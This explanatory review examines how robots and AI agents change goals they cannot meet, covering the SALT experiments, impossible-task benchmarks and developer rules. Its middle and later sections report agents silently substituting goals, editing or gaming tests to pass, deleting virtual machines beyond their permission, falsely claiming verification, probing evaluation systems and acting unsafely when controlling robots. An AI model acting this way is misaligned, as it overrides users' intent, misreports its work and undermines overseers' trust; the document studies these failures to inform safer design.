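The robot needs this value before it moves, so Jeong and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it. The network was correct about 95% of the time for a simulated vehicle driving through a narrow passage, and about 75% of the time for a simulated arm lifting a red mug, a red bowl or a brown bowl. Their figures for the arm imply that the robot would have succeeded in 47% of the cases where the network predicted failure, so SALT would have looked for a substitute unnecessarily in those cases. The researchers deliberately tested the arm in borderline situations,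 so this share should be lower in ordinary use.

Other ways of predicting failure did worse overall. One method used five copies of the controller and stopped the robot when they disagreed on the next action. With the arm, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 74% for SALT in the same test, and it asked for help in about 60% of cases. It missed fewer failures, at 5% of all cases compared with SALT's 12%. But disagreement shows only that the robot is unsure and doesn't give it another goal to propose.

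### Four ways to measure nearness

The formula leaves open how to measure $d$. Jeong and colleagues tried four measures:

- *Physical distance* is how far apart two goals are in space. It suits a vehicle that can't reach a particular spot, but two objects can stand side by side on a table and have nothing else in common.
- *Text similarity* is the cosine similarity of embeddings from BERT, an older language model. The text describes the object and the intent.
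- *A language model's judgment* comes from GPT-4o. The prompt gives it the intent and the requested object and asks "which item is the closest related to it?"
- *SIRL* starts from 20 hand-chosen features of each object, such as its colour, material and function. It learns which of them matter for each intent from judgments about which two of three objects are most alike.

All but the first take the intent into account. But GPT-4o was asked about relatedness, so it could favour a complement, such as a saucer for someone who asked for a cup. Asking "Which of these would the user accept instead?" would have been closer to the problem.

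### Ten kitchen objects

The first test compared the last three measures on ten kitchen objects, including cups, bowls, mugs and teapots. The three intents were sorting the kitchen by colour, microwaving soup, and serving wine at a formal dinner. For each intent, the researchers chose five objects that someone might request, and each measure ranked the other nine as replacements. A simulated person, programmed with the features that mattered for each intent, supplied the correct ranking.

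SIRL picked the simulated person's top choice in 12 of the 15 cases, and text similarity and GPT-4o each did so in 9. Random picks would be right in fewer than two. When the simulated person wanted to sort by colour and asked for a red mug, both text similarity and GPT-4o chose a white mug. The descriptions of the two mugs differ by only one word, as do those of the tables for two and for four.

A lead of three cases out of 15 is weak evidence that SIRL is better. Even if SIRL got right every case the other measure did, plus three more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. SIRL also had two large advantages. Its 20 features included the colours and materials that the other measures had to infer from a description, and it learned from the answers of the same simulated person who later marked the test. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this privileged access and list the simulated person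 as a limitation. The test shows that a measure can learn one person's idea of similarity from that person's answers, but not how well SIRL would do with a real person.

The researchers also scored the complete rankings. Nine replacements form 36 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs that a measure put in the same order as the simulated person did. SIRL was again the most consistent, and its advantage was clearest for the formal dinner. GPT-4o usually beat text similarity on this score, although the two had tied on top choices.

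Jeong and colleagues describe this score as more suitable than Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of rank agreement, because it gives a wrongly ordered pair 0 instead of −1. They reason that the order near the bottom of the list hardly matters and shouldn't count against a measure. But if $R$ is their score and there are no ties,

$$\tau=2R-1$$

so the two scores always put the measures in the same order. Like Spearman's correlation, both give a swap at the top of the list no more weight than one at the bottom.

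The correct top choice was usually among each measure's first three. A robot using GPT-4o could therefore have done better by offering three objects and letting the person choose, though its question would have been slightly longer.

### Twenty people and three objects

For the second test, 20 people from university laboratories looked at a table with a red mug, a red bowl and a brown bowl. For each object, they said which of the other two they would accept in its place, first for drinking soup and then for sorting the kitchen by colour. The researchers ran SALT, this time including physical distance, from 1,000 random starting positions for each request and checked whether its choice was one people had accepted.

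With SIRL or GPT-4o, SALT agreed with people 70% to 100% of the time. However, the score also counts every case in which the robot could fetch the original object, and so had nothing to replace. If the robot can do this from a share $p$ of starting positions, and people accept a share $a$ of the substitutes it proposes from the others, the score is

$$A=p+(1-p)\,a$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can fetch the requested object 60% of the time and people accept half of its substitutes. Its score is $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$, well above the 50% acceptance rate for its substitutes. The robot could always pick up the brown bowl, so $p$, the probability of fetching the requested object, was 1, and even a robot that chose its substitutes at random would have scored 100% on that request.

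Jeong and colleagues also report results for the cases that did need a substitute. SIRL and GPT-4o still did consistently better than the other two measures, and physical distance did badly in most of them. When the robot couldn't pick up the red bowl, text similarity agreed with people only 2.13% of the time for soup and 10% of the time for sorting by colour.

With only two alternatives, a measure has to be wrong almost every time to score so low. People presumably wanted the brown bowl for soup and the red mug for the colour sort. If so, text similarity mostly picked the mug for soup and the brown bowl for the colour sort. Including the intent in the text seems to have changed the answer without improving it. Earlier results on numbers and negation raised the suspicion that cosine similarity is unsafe for choosing substitute goals. This result supports that suspicion, but it comes from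 only one old embedding model and one bowl.

GPT-4o's good result is also less impressive than it looks. It made the white-mug mistake when choosing from nine objects. Here it had only two, one the right colour and the other the right shape, so the intent was almost enough to identify the answer. In some starting positions, the robot may also have been able to lift only one of them, in which case every measure would have led to the same proposal.

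*From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019) describes an earlier comparison that gave people more options. A program called ERSATZ chose replacements for 11 missing tools, each time from five random objects, and 21 human experts answered the same questions. The program's choices were similar to the experts' in all 11 cases. This problem is easier than Jeong and colleagues' because a tool usually has one obvious job that most random objects can't do, whereas someone might want a red bowl for soup or for a colour scheme.

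### When neither alternative will do

Seven of the 20 people (35%) would not accept either bowl in place of the red mug for drinking soup. So when the robot couldn't lift the mug, its agreement with people couldn't exceed 65%, however well it measured how close a substitute each bowl was.

SALT proposes the nearest goal that the robot can achieve, however distant it is, so it always proposes something unless no goal is achievable. A simple fix would be to set a maximum distance and have the robot report failure when no achievable goal falls within it. The right maximum would depend on the person and the intent, and the robot could learn it from the proposals that people reject.

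Because SALT asks first, the seven people would only have to say no. A robot that substituted without asking would have brought them soup in a bowl. However, nobody in the study had this conversation with a robot. The participants said in advance which objects they would accept and never drank the soup, so the test measures acceptance, not satisfaction. Jeong and colleagues call for a rigorous user study.

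Nobody appears to have repeated either test with a newer language model. Jeong and colleagues last revised the paper in March 2025, and GPT-4o is several generations old. A current model would probably exclude a white mug from a red collection. The ten-object test has only 15 questions and would take minutes to rerun. A better version would use real people instead of a simulated person and let them answer "none of these".

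### Later robots that change the goal

Researchers have since built several robots that respond to impossible requests, though none of these studies tests the substitutes against people's judgments, as the SALT study did. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes *IVA*, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. IVA was trained on pairs of possible and impossible instructions. It learned to question requests that make no sense, such as "open the middle block" when the scene contains only drawers, and to propose something possible instead.

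In 225 simulated episodes, IVA recognised every request for a plausible but missing object and 97.78% of absurd requests, such as "open the top elephant". The detection score depends only on whether the model accepted or questioned the instruction, so proposing a terrible alternative would not lower it. IVA completed only about 43% of the possible tasks. It can propose a drawer that exists and then fail to open it, the problem SALT's safety value addresses.

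Without such training, robots of this kind often pursue another goal without saying so. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. When the instruction described an impossible action, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model completed some other task in 61% to 73% of episodes. All six models started moving even when the instruction was blank. Training a GR00T model to hold still when it had no real instruction, such as "xxx", stopped it from completing tasks in those cases, but didn't stop it from starting to move when the instruction was impossible.

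Household robots that plan with language models substitute more deliberately. Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning*, describe a system that uses GPT-4o to rewrite a goal when a conventional planning program can't find a way to achieve it. It does this in two steps:

1. A *shift* looks for other objects that could serve the same function, such as spoons when there are no clean forks.
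2. A *relaxation* weakens the goal by removing restrictions, starting with the ones GPT-4o considers least important. For example, "this cup" may become "any cup".

A real robot asked to bring four snacks for children found only three, so it brought those and a can of cola. The researchers explain that the other drink available was wine, which is unsuitable for children. Cola may be a sensible choice, but some parents would rather have had only the three snacks, and the procedure gives them no way to say so.

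Across 141 simulated tasks, changing the goal raised the share that ended in a workable plan from 67% to 92%. This increase is weak evidence that the new goals were good substitutes. A new goal is a relaxation of the original if every outcome that satisfies the original also satisfies the new one, so relaxing a goal can't make it harder to achieve. If a goal is relaxed far enough, any outcome satisfies it, and the robot can succeed by doing nothing.

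Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, score success in the opposite way. The benchmark they use counts a task as successful only if the agent meets every condition of the original goal, so a substitute that breaks one of those conditions is a failure even if the person would have been happy with it. When a step fails, their simulated household agent first checks whether the step is necessary and whether it has missed some preparation. It then looks for a workaround, which may involve a different object. With GPT-4o, the whole recovery procedure raised success from 24.9% to 36.5% on one of the benchmark's two test sets.

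So one score accepts any goal the robot can reach and the other accepts only the original, and a good substitute lies somewhere between the two. *CarryOn* (2026), a robot assistant, avoids having to judge substitutes by forbidding them. Its instructions forbid the language model from changing the object a person named, even if that object is missing or another would be easier to pick up. The stated reason is that fetching the wrong object can't be undone later, while "not-found fails fast and can be corrected." The model also has to name whatever is missing. This is safer than silent substitution, but the person has to think of the alternative themselves.

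### Current models at the controls

Two recent studies tested whether language models take a safe alternative when one is available. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlled a robot arm in 15 trials with instructions such as to put a knife in a toy basket. When asked beforehand whether to go ahead, the model declined every time, and in most cases suggested keeping the item separate and asking an adult. When controlling the arm, it attempted the dangerous action in all 15 trials and never used the safe alternative.

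*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap in six current models. Ten tasks had a safe alternative. In one of them, someone wants a knife moved off a chopping board, and the robot can put it in a child's toy box or on a clear strip of worktop. The models handled each task both by giving a single answer and by controlling a robot step by step.

| Model | Took safe alternative (single answer) | Took safe alternative (in control) | Acted unsafely (in control) | Declined or asked (in control) |
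|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 68% | 53% | 3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 34% | 42% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49% | 23% | 66% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 16% | 0% | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% | 16% | 0% | 84% |

On average, the models took the safe alternative in 55% of single answers but only 29% of the time when they controlled the simulated arm. Some of this drop may come from the way Alt scored the answers. A model giving a single answer could put the knife in a knife block it had imagined, but a model controlling the arm had to move the knife to a place that existed in the simulator.

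When the models were in control, having a safe alternative cut unsafe actions from 40% to 25%. Alt suggests that some unsafe actions came from a drive to finish the task rather than indifference to the danger. If so, giving a robot an acceptable substitute may be safer than only telling it to refuse.

These alternatives are mostly safer ways of doing what the person asked, so they are easier to accept than a brown bowl in place of a red one. Alt also decided which alternatives were acceptable, without asking any users. The last column combines refusals with questions, so a robot that asked "Shall I put the knife on the worktop instead?", as SALT would, counts the same as one that refused.

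## Software agents that change a task they cannot complete

Software agents that book travel, fill in forms and write code also receive requests they can't carry out. If Lucia has no table for four on Friday at seven, an agent could do any of the following:

- stop and report that Lucia is full
- report it and propose nine o'clock or another restaurant
- book another restaurant without asking
- claim that it has booked the table, though it hasn't

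An agent asked to book a table at Lucia, which is full, makes a silent substitution if it books another restaurant without asking. This can have three causes. The agent may not have noticed that Lucia was full. It may have noticed but wrongly believed that the guest would accept any Italian restaurant. Or it may have expected the guest to object and gone ahead anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks. Only the second cause is a disagreement about substitutes. Teaching an agent what people accept could correct that mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent that already expects the guest to object.

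### A column called "Company eye"

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave language models requests that were impossible in the software they were using. In one case, an agent had to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye", a randomly generated phrase that matched no column. The researchers saved everything an agent could see when the problem became visible, then asked each model for its next action. Another model, o4-mini, gave the action full marks for reporting the problem, partial marks for looking further or waiting, and none for carrying on as if the goal were possible.

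The researchers published the share of actions that got no marks, along with an average score. If partial marks are worth half, the other two shares follow from these figures:

| Model | Carried on | Looked further or waited | Reported the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% |
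| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% |

Of these five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on least often, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to tell the user what was wrong. A reasoning model from DeepSeek reported the problem about 41% of the time, though some of the cases were too long for it to attempt. All these models are now old. The marks given by o4-mini are only a rough guide, because they matched human marks 76% of the time in a sample from the whole benchmark.

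GPT-4o was asked for "Company eye" and selected a column called "Company". Its written reasoning switched from one name to the other without mentioning the difference. It may have misread the request or taken "eye" for a typing error, as a human assistant might. Nobody had a purpose in asking for "Company eye", so the test can't be used to judge whether "Company" was a good substitute.

Another agent had to order six laptops with a configuration option that didn't exist. It set the quantity and went to place the order without the option. Zhang and colleagues attribute such omissions to weak instruction-following rather than a deliberate decision, because the agents' reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed the problem. This explanation is plausible, but agents don't always write down what led them to act.

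### When a tool is missing

To create impossible tasks, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (May 2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had three models complete tasks with a fixed set of tools, such as a search function or a payment service, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This gave them 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 and judged 95% of them truly impossible. In eight of the 15 exceptions, a remaining tool could do the same job. For example, the researchers had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. The procedure compared tools only by name, so it missed substitutes that a person would notice.

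Nine models then attempted the tasks, with instructions to judge first whether each task was possible and, if it wasn't, to answer only with the word STOP and a reason. The *false-continue rate* is the share of impossible tasks on which a model didn't stop. The table gives each model's average rate over four sets of tasks, and its rate on the set that simulates customer service for shops and airlines, which is the closest of the four to restaurant bookings.

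| Model | Average | Shops and airlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% |

These rates don't measure how often agents replaced the goal. The instructions banned workarounds, and the scoring counted any answer without a clear refusal as continuing. When the largest Qwen model reasoned before answering, it sometimes suggested outside services that the user could try, which counted against it. The scoring would therefore treat an agent that suggested another restaurant the same as an agent that booked one without asking.

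The paper also reports that agents correctly completed many of the impossible tasks, with GPT-5.5 completing 223. However, for all nine models these counts equal the number of false continues, so they probably include wrong answers too. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 the agent had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public datasets. An agent that answers from memory has changed its method rather than the goal, and a user who only wants the answer may not mind as long as it is right.

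Some agents probably continued because they hadn't noticed that a tool was missing. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 58% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 3% to 4% when it planned the task for another model to carry out. Listing the necessary tools in advance may make a missing one obvious. But Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

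### Passing the tests instead of writing the program

Programmers often describe what a piece of code should do and write tests to check it. They want the code to pass the tests by doing what they described. Usually, an agent that writes code matching the description also passes the tests, and vice versa. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests so that they contradicted the description. If the description implied that the answer was 2, for example, a test might require 3. The agents' instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass the changed tests only by disobeying its instructions.

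OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in large software projects when a single test was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it passed 2.9%.

On short problems with contradictory tests, pass rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When told only to write the code and not modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, passed more than 85% of the time. With the strict instructions, GPT-5 passed 1% of the time and o3 passed 33%. GPT-5's improvement is consistent with it having misjudged what the programmer wanted. The looser wording left some doubt about whether the tests or the description mattered more, and GPT-5 rarely followed the tests once the strict instructions removed that doubt. Misjudgment is a less likely explanation for o3's remaining 33%.

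Unclear instructions can't explain GPT-5's results on the large projects either, because it already had the strict version there. When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Both models could evidently recognise many of the faulty tests, even among so many files. Without this option, they received a report of the failed tests after each attempt and had to try again, which may have pushed them towards cheating. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

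How an agent passed the tests can also indicate whether it had given up on writing correct code. In one task, GPT-5 had to make a value equal two different pieces of text at once, so it wrote code that made the value count as equal to any text. It is hard to imagine an agent believing that this would satisfy the programmer. By contrast, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a false claim in a test, it corrected the claim and explained why in a comment. This also counted as cheating, because the instructions forbade changing the tests, but it was consistent with what the programmer wanted the code to do. On tasks with contradictory tests in large projects, Claude models cheated mainly by modifying tests, so their scores may overstate how often they gave up on writing correct code.

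Other cases are ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program stop using some outdated settings, but a faulty test required the program to prefer one of them. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model was making a deliberate excuse or had misunderstood the task.

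### What the agents knew

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It found that the models showed awareness that users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked about it. This suggests that the models knowingly departed from what users wanted, rather than misjudging it.

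METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against a user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something. Because METR chose only clear cases, the catalogue can't show whether agents go against a user's intention knowingly more often than by misjudgment.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less consistent signs of awareness in newer models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system without breaking certain rules. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. When AISI asked about this afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, as AISI acknowledges, but others may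 have been making excuses.

The models' written reasoning didn't settle whether they knowingly took forbidden actions or misjudged what was allowed. Often it didn't mention the forbidden action at all. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. That was a knowing departure if the model concluded that the action was cheating, but a misjudgment if it wrongly concluded that the action was allowed. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

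OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of an agent replacing one goal with another. A user gave an agent running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that can hold someone's work). When the agent couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. Someone who names three machines to delete presumably wants to keep the rest, even though their descriptions may be similar.

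OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The second is a misjudgment about what users accept, but an overeager agent might go ahead even if it expected them to object. OpenAI doesn't explain which led to the virtual machine case. In another case, the agent wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. Better knowledge of substitutes wouldn't have prevented this false claim. OpenAI found that serious misbehaviour was rare, but more common than with the previous model, GPT-5.5.

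GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its task. In an OpenAI test of difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a smaller improvement in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

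An agent can also learn to stay within its task without learning which substitutes people want. In Alt's robot experiments, Astra avoided unsafe actions but seldom took the safe alternative.

### Telling misjudgment from knowing departure

Researchers could distinguish the three causes of silent substitution by changing what the agent knows, or by asking it what it expects. The table lists the results expected under each cause.

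| Test | Didn't notice the problem | Misjudged the person | Knew and went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the original goal is impossible | It stops or asks | It still substitutes | It still substitutes |
| Tell it that the person would reject the substitute | It may still substitute by mistake | It stops or asks | It still substitutes |
| Ask it beforehand whether the person would accept the substitute | Either answer | "Yes" | "No" |

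The stricter instructions in *ImpossibleBench* come close to the second test, but none of these studies asked users whether they would accept the result. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 silent substitutions and users reject 60 of them. A separate copy of the same model, asked in advance, predicted that users would accept 45 of those 60 and reject the other 15. If the agent had noticed the original problem each time, the 45 would look like misjudgments, while in the other 15 cases the agent would seem to have known that users would object. A developer could reduce the misjudgments by training the model on the substitutes that users accept, but reducing the other 15 would require changing how the model acts on what it already knows.

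However, the answers might not reflect the agent's reasoning when it acted. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* showed with a robot arm that even if a model can give the right answer in conversation, that doesn't prove it considers that answer during a task.

Tests can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. OpenAI found that when coding tasks were impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly likely to reason about how it would be graded. A model that treats a task as a possible test may try to work out what would score well instead of what a user would accept.

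### Explicit rules for changing a goal

Older planning programs make it easier to see why a goal changed, because they treat the change as a separate step. In *goal reasoning*, a branch of AI planning, an agent can revise its goals as well as its plans. One common approach, *goal-driven autonomy*, has four steps:

1. The agent compares what has happened with what it expected.
2. If they differ, it looks for an explanation.
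3. It forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one.
4. It decides which of its goals to pursue now.

In the 1990s the computer scientists Michael Cox and Manuela Veloso proposed that a planner could transform goals much as it chooses actions, with conditions that must hold before each change. Cox and colleagues later gave the example of a simulated builder that has to join blocks with mortar. If there isn't enough mortar, the goal changes from firmly joined blocks to merely stacked ones.

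A rule for the birthday dinner might be: "If Lucia has no table at the requested hour, and the host has agreed to any time up to nine, choose the nearest free time." Anyone can check whether the program applied this rule and whether its conditions were true. If the host is unhappy with the booking, either the rule or the information behind it was wrong. The program doesn't separately predict what the host would accept, so it can't choose a time despite predicting that the host would reject it.

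The disadvantage is that someone has to write the rules in advance. The host may want Lucia, an early table and step-free access for a guest in a wheelchair, and find that no booking offers all three. A rule about changing the time doesn't help decide which one to give up. Conditions such as a shortage of mortar also specify when the original goal cannot be achieved, but not whether the person would accept the new one. A designer can address this by having the program ask the person first, as SALT does.

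### Developers' rules for language models

Developers of language models also write rules about departing from a request, but the model has to interpret them. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude may suggest "a safer route to the underlying goal" when it declines a request, but it should "not actively do something other than what was originally requested" unless explicitly asked.

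The constitution also covers obstacles Claude meets during long tasks, such as a failed test or a refused permission. It warns against motivated reasoning towards "conclusions that would let it finish some version of the task", and allows Claude to report that it can't see how to do the task as specified. This applies directly to the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, where passing the tests was one version of the task.

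OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on agreeing limits in advance. Under its rules for agents, added in 2025, a model should work within a scope the user has accepted. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects it may cause and when it has to pause for approval. OpenAI also wants its models to follow both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it.

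Under Anthropic's rule, the assistant would propose nine o'clock for the dinner at Lucia and wait for an answer. Under OpenAI's rules, the host could agree at the start to a table at any Italian restaurant before eight, and the assistant could then book one without asking again. The difference may be small in practice, because if the host told Claude the same thing, it would be part of the request.

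Both companies' rules forbid what GPT-5.6 Sol did to the virtual machines, but they are less useful for honest misjudgments. If an agent interprets "Company eye" as meaning "Company", it won't identify the change as a departure from the request, so a rule against departures won't stop it.

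## What a mismatch costs a system that substitutes goals

An agent that misjudges, in good faith, which goals a person would accept as substitutes may leave that person with a slightly late dinner or no dinner at all. A short distance between two goals can guarantee a small loss if the agent's measure of distance includes everything the person cares about, but if the measure leaves something out, even a substitute at distance zero can be worthless.

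### When a short distance guarantees a small loss

Let $u(g)$ be the person's satisfaction with a goal $g$, and let $d$ be the distance between two goals in the machine's space. Suppose that satisfaction changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance. If the person asked for $g_H$ and the machine delivers $g_R$, then

$$|u(g_H)-u(g_R)|\le L\,d(g_H,g_R)$$

$$\text{loss}=u(g_H)-u(g_R)\le L\,d(g_H,g_R)$$

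The first line is the assumption, and the second follows because a number is never larger than its absolute value. The bound holds whether a change is for better or worse, so the machine doesn't have to determine which it is.

Since the original goal is unavailable, it is fairer to compare the system's substitute with the best available alternative. The same bound on the loss applies if the person would not like any alternative more than the original. If some alternative would be better than the original, as takeaway was for the hungry family, the person could lose more than the bound by not getting it.

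Suppose, with invented numbers, that the birthday host's satisfaction runs from 0 to 100 and that $L=15$. The machine counts one unit for each hour of delay, three for a change of restaurant and four for each missing seat. The last two columns show what happens if the machine ignores seats.

| Alternative | True loss | Distance | Largest possible loss, $L\times d$ | Distance without seats | $L\times d$ without seats |
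|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucia at nine | 20 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Other restaurant at seven | 40 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| Table for two at Lucia at seven | 100 | 8 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

With seats included, every true loss is within its bound. If seats are left out, the table for two counts as identical to the request, so the machine offers it first and the host loses everything. A larger $L$ can't fix this, because it is multiplied by a distance of zero.

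Giving seats a tiny weight hardly helps. If each missing seat counted for 0.05 units, the table for two would be at distance 0.1, and $L$ would have to be 1,000 to cover the loss. The bound for Lucia at nine would then be 2,000 points on a 100-point scale. Text embeddings may often give this little weight to a difference that matters, as when SALT's text measure picked a white mug to replace a red one.

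Hard limits cause the same trouble even when the machine leaves nothing out. If the children must eat by half past seven, satisfaction might fall by 80 points in one minute, which makes $L$ 4,800 points per hour. With foods, satisfaction can also fall steeply close to the original, since similar replacements may satisfy less.

### Why the nearest option may be an error

An assistant that offers the nearest available goal picks the one with the smallest estimated distance from the original goal. An estimate can be small because the goal is close or because the assistant has underestimated the distance. The estimate for the chosen goal is therefore more likely to be too low than the estimates for the others.

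*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in people who choose whichever option has the highest estimated value. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average. This shortfall shrinks when the options' true values differ. A 2007 correction to the paper gives a shortfall of 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of picking the best option is 73% in the first case and 98% in the second.

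Someone choosing among three equally good restaurants may be disappointed by their pick, but they lose nothing, because the other two would have been no better. Serious harm requires a bad option that occasionally looks very good.

For example, suppose that Lucia at nine is at distance 2 and the machine measures it correctly. Twenty other restaurants are at distance 6. For each of them, the machine has a 5% chance of measuring 1, perhaps because it confuses two restaurants with similar names, and otherwise measures 6.26. Its average measurement is 6, which is exactly right. But the chance that at least one of the twenty gets a measurement of 1 is

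$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

and the machine then books that restaurant. If each unit of distance costs the host 10 points, the machine expects a loss of 10 and the host loses 60. With five such restaurants this would happen 23% of the time, and with a hundred it would happen 99% of the time. A longer search makes this assistant worse.

When the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect grows more slowly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about AI systems that keep whichever change to themselves scores best, gives a formula for the average overstatement. Leaving aside errors common to all the options, it is

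$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurements, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $\kappa_K$ is 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

A maximum distance would stop SALT from proposing hopeless substitutes, but it wouldn't remove the effect. The same paper considers a harmful change with a true effect of −1 and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1. If the system accepts the change only when it looks beneficial, the average error among accepted changes is 1.53. A distance limit would likewise reject many bad substitutes, but those that passed would be the ones whose distance the machine had underestimated most.

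Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. Suppose that alternatives are typically at distance 5. A sushi bar has a measured distance of 2, but the measurement is only 50% reliable, so its adjusted distance is $5-0.5\times3=3.5$. Lucia at nine has a measured distance of 3 with 90% reliability, so its adjusted distance is $5-0.9\times2=3.2$, which makes it nearer than the sushi bar after adjustment.

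This works only if the machine can identify which measurements are unreliable. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and well calibrated overall, yet the option it ranks highest looks nearly as good as the true best one and is worth nothing. Splitting the data into separate samples doesn't expose the problem, because the error comes from the form of the model and not from chance. A missing feature is the same kind of error, so a machine that ignores seats will put the table for two at distance zero however often it measures.

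### Objectives that leave something out

Leaving out a feature can do more damage when a machine actively pushes the world towards its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person values, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person is always better off with more of any attribute, other things equal.
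- Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The robot's objective never changes, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad for the person.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could give up more of that attribute to gain some of one that its objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then prove that the person's satisfaction eventually falls below any given level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough.

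Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. With invented starting values of 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for the other two, the total is 16. The system maximises only revenue and engagement. If it shifts resources to them evenly from the other two, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, so someone who checked early would see only improvement. The total then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at zero.

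A booking assistant can do less harm, because it chooses from a list and then stops. But if it judged substitutes by place, time and number of seats and ignored price, it might pay £500 for another diner's reservation to get a table five minutes closer to the requested time of seven.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the theorem doesn't quite explain why such objectives fail. The harm depends on how far the missing attributes can fall, and sometimes they can't fall far. In Neth's example, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ matter equally, neither can be negative, and $2^x+2^y$ can't exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone gives a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each (a total of 6) but better than starting with 2 of each (a total of 4). Neth also objects that the fourth assumption rules out any limit on how bad things can get for the person, although an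 objective could clearly fail even with such a limit.

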